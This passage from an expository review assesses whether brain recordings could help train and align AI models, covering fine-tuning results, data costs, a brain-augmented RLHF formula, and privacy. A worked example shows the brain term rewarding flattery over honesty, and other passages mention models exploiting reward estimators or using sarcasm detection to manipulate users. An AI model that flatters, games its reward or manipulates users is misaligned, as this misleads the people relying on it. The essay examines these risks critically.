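| BERT-large | 59.2% (16 runs) | 62.0% (28 runs) |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% (18 runs) | 80.6% (4 runs) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% (3 runs) | 52.9% (9 runs) |

The results show no consistent pattern, and runs of the same model varied widely. With ETHICS alone, the best DeBERTa run reached 92.3%, but the average was 64.1%. This much noise could easily hide an effect of a few points.

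Brain alignment did not rise either. For BERT-large, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.217 before fine-tuning and 0.213 after tuning on both datasets. For DeBERTa, it went from 0.271 to 0.273. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model with more human-like moral representations would make better moral judgments, because it never produced such a model. It is evidence only that this fine-tuning method does not work with this amount of data.

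Karpov and colleagues mainly blame the shortage of data and call for larger datasets on moral reasoning. This is plausible because the speech models gained less when they had fewer scans. But the method was also crude, and more data might not have fixed that. It compressed each scan into 1,024 regions, usually sampled only one or a few moments per scenario, and predicted all the regions' activity from a single summary token in the model. The team had also hoped to show that the scans add something beyond the participants' own ratings of the same scenarios, but never ran that comparison.

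A study of social perception had more success. Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, used scans of six people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They tuned a small audio-video model to predict activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a region that responds to social interaction. The model became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even when the test included no *Friends* clips. Further training on the same episodes without scans did not produce this gain.

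Policzer and colleagues compared the tuned model with the original and with the one trained on episodes alone. They did not report results with shuffled scans or another brain region, so it is hard to say whether the social content of the scans caused the improvement. The improvement also did not extend to judging emotion or sentiment in YouTube clips of people talking to the camera.

### Capability and safety

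The measured gains are in recognising speech, handling grammar, solving logic puzzles and spotting sarcasm. These are capabilities, and a more capable model is not necessarily safer. Better sarcasm detection, for example, could help a model understand its users or manipulate them. Mineault and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet clearly demonstrated a benefit of brain fine-tuning that bears directly on AI safety. Even a large improvement on ETHICS would not have shown that a model behaves ethically, since it can predict which actions people condemn and still take them.

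Supporters can reply that some capabilities matter for safety, because a model has to understand what people mean before it can do what they want. If the argument from shortcuts is right, brain data should also improve performance on unfamiliar inputs in particular, which is one of the roadmap's safety goals. The evidence for this is mixed. Xiao and colleagues' models improved on longer problems and on a new type of logic, and the bilingual scans helped with other languages. But the sarcasm model's improvement did not extend from sitcoms to YouTube, a much smaller change than the ones that worry safety researchers.

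## When would brain data be worth more than behavioural data?

In several of these experiments, a cheaper source did about as well as the brain. The source was pixel similarities for one of the vision models and a text model's activity for the speech models. Mineault and colleagues want brain data to show a clear advantage over behavioural data before anyone starts recording on a large scale. They say it could do so by costing less per bit of information or by containing information that behaviour doesn't reveal.

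### The price of a bit

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across many languages, and many other kinds of behaviour carry at most about 10, according to an estimate that Mineault and colleagues cite. The table shows some of the rates they found for recovering information from brain recordings. The last column gives the break-even price of an hour of recording, relative to the price of an hour of behavioural data at 10 bits per second. Above that price, the recording costs more per bit than the behavioural data.

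| Recording method | What researchers decoded | Bits per second | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Speech | 13.33 | 133% |
| fMRI | Text | 6.95 | 70% |
| Implanted electrodes | Handwriting | 6.56 | 66% |
| fMRI | Images | 3.24 | 32% |
| EEG | Spelling | 1.31 | 13% |
| Functional ultrasound (sound waves that track blood flow) | Intended movements | 0.087 | 0.9% |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, or fNIRS (light that tracks blood flow) | Three mental states | 0.078 | 0.8% |

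EEG can reach 16.86 bits per second, but only when people stare at targets that flicker at different rates. The recording then shows which target the person is looking at, and a model can learn little from that.

For fMRI the ratio is 6.95 / 10, or about 0.70. If an hour of labelling cost $20, an hour of scanning would have to cost less than $14. Compared with speech, the limit falls to 18%, or about $3.60. Mineault and colleagues give no prices, but at equal wages scanning can't break even at this rate, because it also requires a room, a technician and coolant for the magnet. It could break even against highly paid specialists, but only if the people in the scanner were paid less, and they would then probably lack the specialists' knowledge.

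Mineault and colleagues also consider fMRI too expensive to scale up and would keep it for proofs of concept. That leaves implanted electrodes, sheets of electrodes on the brain's surface, and functional ultrasound. One electrode sheet, not yet used in humans when they wrote, decoded what the subject was seeing at 45 bits per second. The ultrasound figure comes from a very small volume of brain, and a field of view thousands of times larger is possible in theory. But electrodes require surgery, and ultrasound usually requires an opening in the skull. An hour of recording may be cheap once the device is in place, but operating on a whole workforce of annotators is not realistic.

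### What the rates leave out

These rates come from research on brain-computer interfaces, which aims to recover something specific, such as the letter a paralysed person wants to type, rather than to train a model. The fMRI figure for text comes from *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (Antonello, Sarma and colleagues, 2024). In one of the paper's samples, the original speaker mentions having no baby and being free to leave at any time, while the text decoded from one participant is about drinking a lot after someone left. Even a perfect decoder would only return the original words, which the developer already has. A model might learn something from how the brain represents those words, but the decoding rate doesn't measure that.

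The benchmark of 10 bits per second for behaviour is just as unreliable. A rater who spends a minute reading two answers and then picks one provides at most one bit, or about 0.017 bits per second, which is far below the benchmark and even below the fNIRS figure. Researchers therefore can't conclude much from comparing rates until they know which bits improve a model.

Maël Donoso, who works for the Swiss company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, argues against pricing brain data as if it needed a separate session. Many developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers people would prefer. Donoso's *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, proposes recording the raters' EEG while they work. The headsets should add little to the cost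 of the session, so the EEG needs to add only a little information to be worth recording.

This is the right way to count the cost, and the benefit should be counted the same way. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), ten people judged whether computer-generated images satisfied them. The best classifier predicted the judgment from EEG with 80.68% accuracy. If its errors were equally common in both directions, each prediction gave about 0.29 bits of information about the rating, compared with one bit from the button press. A developer who already has the rating gains nothing from a noisier copy of it, however cheap the headset is. The recording has to add information that the rating lacks, so the argument from cost depends on the argument from hidden information.

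Brain data could be worth more than behavioural data for people who cannot press a button. Zhang and colleagues designed their system for users with speech or motor impairments, although the participants were healthy. Even 0.29 bits could be valuable for users with these impairments, since there may be no behavioural data from them.

### How many hours it takes

Noise removed the gain in robustness in one of the simulations described earlier, and the usual remedy, recording for longer, raises the cost further. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording each person for at least tens of hours and ideally hundreds, with a fitted head mould to keep the participant still and a carefully tuned scanner. The Courtois NeuroMod project, which supplied the *Friends* scans for the sarcasm experiment, recorded people watching six seasons of the show, or roughly 50 hours.

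Much more data exists than this, with about 100,000 hours in open archives by Mineault and colleagues' count. The most plentiful kind, however, is EEG from electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients, whom hospitals often monitor for a week at a time. Unless someone also logged what the patients saw and heard, a model can't be given the matching input. Unlike NeuroMod, large fMRI surveys such as UK Biobank scan many people but spend very little time on each. More recent EEG collections also cover many people. Donoso cites a 2025 model trained on recordings from 25,000 people.

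Technical progress will help less than the trends in neural recording suggest. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with calcium imaging, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 years and 5 years respectively. But calcium imaging, which makes active neurons light up under a microscope, is a method for animal research. Neither trend applies to fMRI or EEG, and neither measures the cost of an hour with a human participant. Models that predict neural activity also tend to improve by a fixed amount each time the data doubles, so exponential growth in recording would bring only steady progress.

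Donoso suggests instead extending the data with predictors like the digital twins described earlier, which could generate synthetic recordings for new material at almost no extra cost. One group has already used synthetic fMRI data to guide a vision model, and a 2026 model predicts brain responses to images, sound and language. But a predictor can't add information about people that wasn't in the original recordings.

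### The behavioural rival

The same trick works with behavioural data, and has produced some of the best results for making models more human-like. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) starts from a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish. According to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture.

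A public dataset called THINGS contains millions of these choices, but they cover only a few thousand images. Large models trained on it directly soon overfit and forget earlier skills. The group got around this in three steps:

1. They froze a strong vision model and trained a small add-on to reproduce the human choices. This became the teacher. It matched people on 61.7% of unseen triplets, where disagreement among people limits any model to about 67%.
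2. The teacher judged millions of new triplets drawn from about a million images.
3. Other vision models, the students, learned to match the teacher's judgments.

The students were then tested on new human choices between broad categories, such as animals and vehicles. Before training, they agreed with the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, and afterwards 66% to 69%. Two people agreed with each other 62% of the time. The students also became unsure about the triplets that people took longest to answer.

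They also improved at ordinary tasks. When they learned each category from a single labelled image, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also rose when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, which is the kind of robustness that would be expected if the argument from shortcuts is right. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, the gain was up to 9.5 percentage points. None of these tests used deliberately altered images, so the results are not directly comparable with most results for brain-trained vision models.

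Mineault and colleagues describe another case in which no participants were scanned. People clicked on the parts of an image that mattered for recognising it. Models trained to attend to those parts resisted some attacks better and matched neurons in the inferior temporal cortex more closely. Behavioural data thus made the models more brain-like, which was supposed to require brain data.

For perception, then, advocates of brain data have to show that it adds something behavioural data doesn't. It is less clear how well the behavioural method works beyond perception. People can pick the odd one out of three pictures in a few seconds, and they could presumably do the same with three short descriptions of lies or broken promises. But the method doesn't work for skills people can't put into words or motives they would rather hide.

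### Information that behaviour does not reveal

Donoso bases the whole case on this second condition. An action is the end product of much richer brain activity, so even an imperfect recording may contain information that the action leaves out. Donoso expects recordings of someone choosing a word to show the reward they anticipated, their confidence, the alternatives they considered and the effort involved.

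For RLHF, this leads to a small change in the quantity that training tries to maximise:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

- x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and E is the average over many prompts and answers.
- θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref is the same probability for a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training.
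- r is the reward, a separate network's estimate of how much people would say they prefer the answer.
- B is a number derived from activity in brain regions that assess value, as a person evaluates the answer.
- α sets how much B counts, and β sets how strongly training discourages the model from drifting away from the reference.

With α = 0 this is ordinary RLHF. The new term adds reward for answers that brain activity suggests the rater values, whatever the rater says. Donoso also suggests other uses, such as giving more weight to confident ratings. A similar formula for reasoning subtracts a penalty when brain activity suggests the next step is unreliable. Donoso concedes that hard problems can take people hours or days, while recordings cover much shorter periods.

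Researchers can estimate many of these hidden quantities without brain data, by asking people how confident they are, timing their hesitations and tracking their eyes. Donoso recommends adding eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance to the brain recordings. To meet the second condition, a brain signal has to add information beyond all of these cheaper measures, not just beyond a single rating.

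The two most relevant experiments don't test whether brain data is worth more than behavioural data. Donoso cites Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence, but their classifier learned to predict the participants' own ratings, so its accuracy only measures how well it reproduces those ratings. The researchers also asked for each rating twice and discarded the trials where the two differed. That makes sense for training a classifier, but it removes the uncertain cases, where a brain recording might have added the most information. The system used the EEG to decide whether to try another image, and didn't retrain the model.

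*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) describes the other experiment, which used fNIRS. 25 people wore a light-emitting headband. In some sessions they watched a program move a robot arm, land a spacecraft or play Flappy Bird, and in others they took the controls. Classifiers then predicted from the recordings how well the task was going. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three, compared with 50% and 33% by chance.

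These scores come from people whose other recordings were in the training data. For a new person, the two-level scores ranged from 44% to 54%, roughly chance. Adding a fifth of the new person's data raised them to between 52% and 57%. Santaniello and colleagues present this as a first step, and they did not train any agent on the signals. The labels also came from the software, which marked the moves after an attempt went wrong, so the classifiers were recovering information the software already had. The experiment shows that a brain signal can track how well a machine is doing, but not that the signal contains a judgment unavailable from other sources.

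### Does the brain's reward signal measure values?

Even if researchers found a reliable signal that ratings miss, it might be the wrong thing to reward. The regions that Donoso would record respond to value, but also to novelty, effort, surprise and the state of the body. The ventral striatum, a deep brain structure that helps predict rewards, can respond to rewards that people don't consciously notice. Donoso considers this automatic response an advantage because it makes the signal more objective. But people's values include judgments about which impulses to resist. For example, a person on a diet may respond strongly to cake and still sincerely choose to decline it.

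For example, a rater might ask a model about their own business plan, which has a serious flaw. The honest answer earns a reward of r = 0.7 and a brain signal of B = 0.2, while a flattering answer earns r = 0.6 and B = 0.9. (These numbers are invented, and the β term is assumed to be the same for both answers.) Ordinary RLHF would therefore reinforce the honest answer more. Adding the brain signal with weight α = 0.2 gives totals of 0.74 for honesty and 0.78 for flattery, so the brain term reverses a sound judgment.

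Supporters reply that the brain term supplements the ratings, so developers could keep its weight, α, small. They also argue that brain data should be compared with ratings, which reward flattery too, rather than with perfect judgment. Donoso also proposes recording several brain regions at once to separate value from novelty, effort and self-control.

The last answer conflicts with the argument on cost. EEG is cheap, but it mainly picks up activity near the surface of the brain. Separating signals from the ventral striatum and its neighbouring regions takes fMRI, which is expensive. Donoso hopes that software will eventually predict fMRI activity from EEG. Until that works well enough for this purpose, the proposal probably can't measure what the formula requires and still be cheap.

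A model in training produces far more answers than people could evaluate in a scanner, so a network would have to estimate B for most of them. Training would then favour any answer whose B the network overestimates, including strange answers that no person has seen. Reward models in ordinary RLHF have the same weakness, and the β term limits the damage in both cases. Donoso suggests training one reward model to predict both ratings and brain signals, since an answer that causes an error in one prediction might not cause an error in the other. That could help, but even with an accurate predictor, the model would learn to produce whatever most excites the brain's reward system, as many products already do without serving their users' values.

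People also differ in how their brains encode things and in what they value. There has been progress on the first difference, which is a technical problem. A speech model tuned on several people needed only a fifth of the usual scans to fit a new listener, and Donoso notes that experiments have improved models with data from as few as six or eight people. But those were language experiments, and people who understand a story in much the same way may disagree about whether its hero behaved well. Averaging their brain signals would hide the disagreement without settling it. Donoso replies that RLHF already depends on fairly small groups of raters, and that brain data might reveal mechanisms all humans share and so reduce cultural bias. The point about raters is fair, but the one about cultural bias is speculative, and shared mechanisms for assigning value don't imply shared values.

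### Consent and mental privacy

A rater chooses what to write but has much less control over what a brain recording picks up. Donoso acknowledges this and calls for stronger consent and clear rules on security, anonymity and ownership. Removing names may not make the data anonymous, since patterns of brain activity can identify individuals.

Consent is especially difficult because the people recorded must agree to inferences that nobody can yet describe. Future discoveries could make it possible to extract new signals from old datasets, which Donoso presents as an advantage. An annotator whose job depends on wearing the headset is also less free to refuse than a laboratory volunteer.

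In the longer term, Donoso suggests that if people come to wear neural devices in daily life, developers could train on the recorded reactions of anyone wearing one while chatting with a model, not just those of paid raters. Donoso argues that such devices would raise privacy questions anyway, and that better-aligned models would be a large benefit to weigh against the risks. That benefit is still hypothetical, but people would lose privacy as soon as the recording began.
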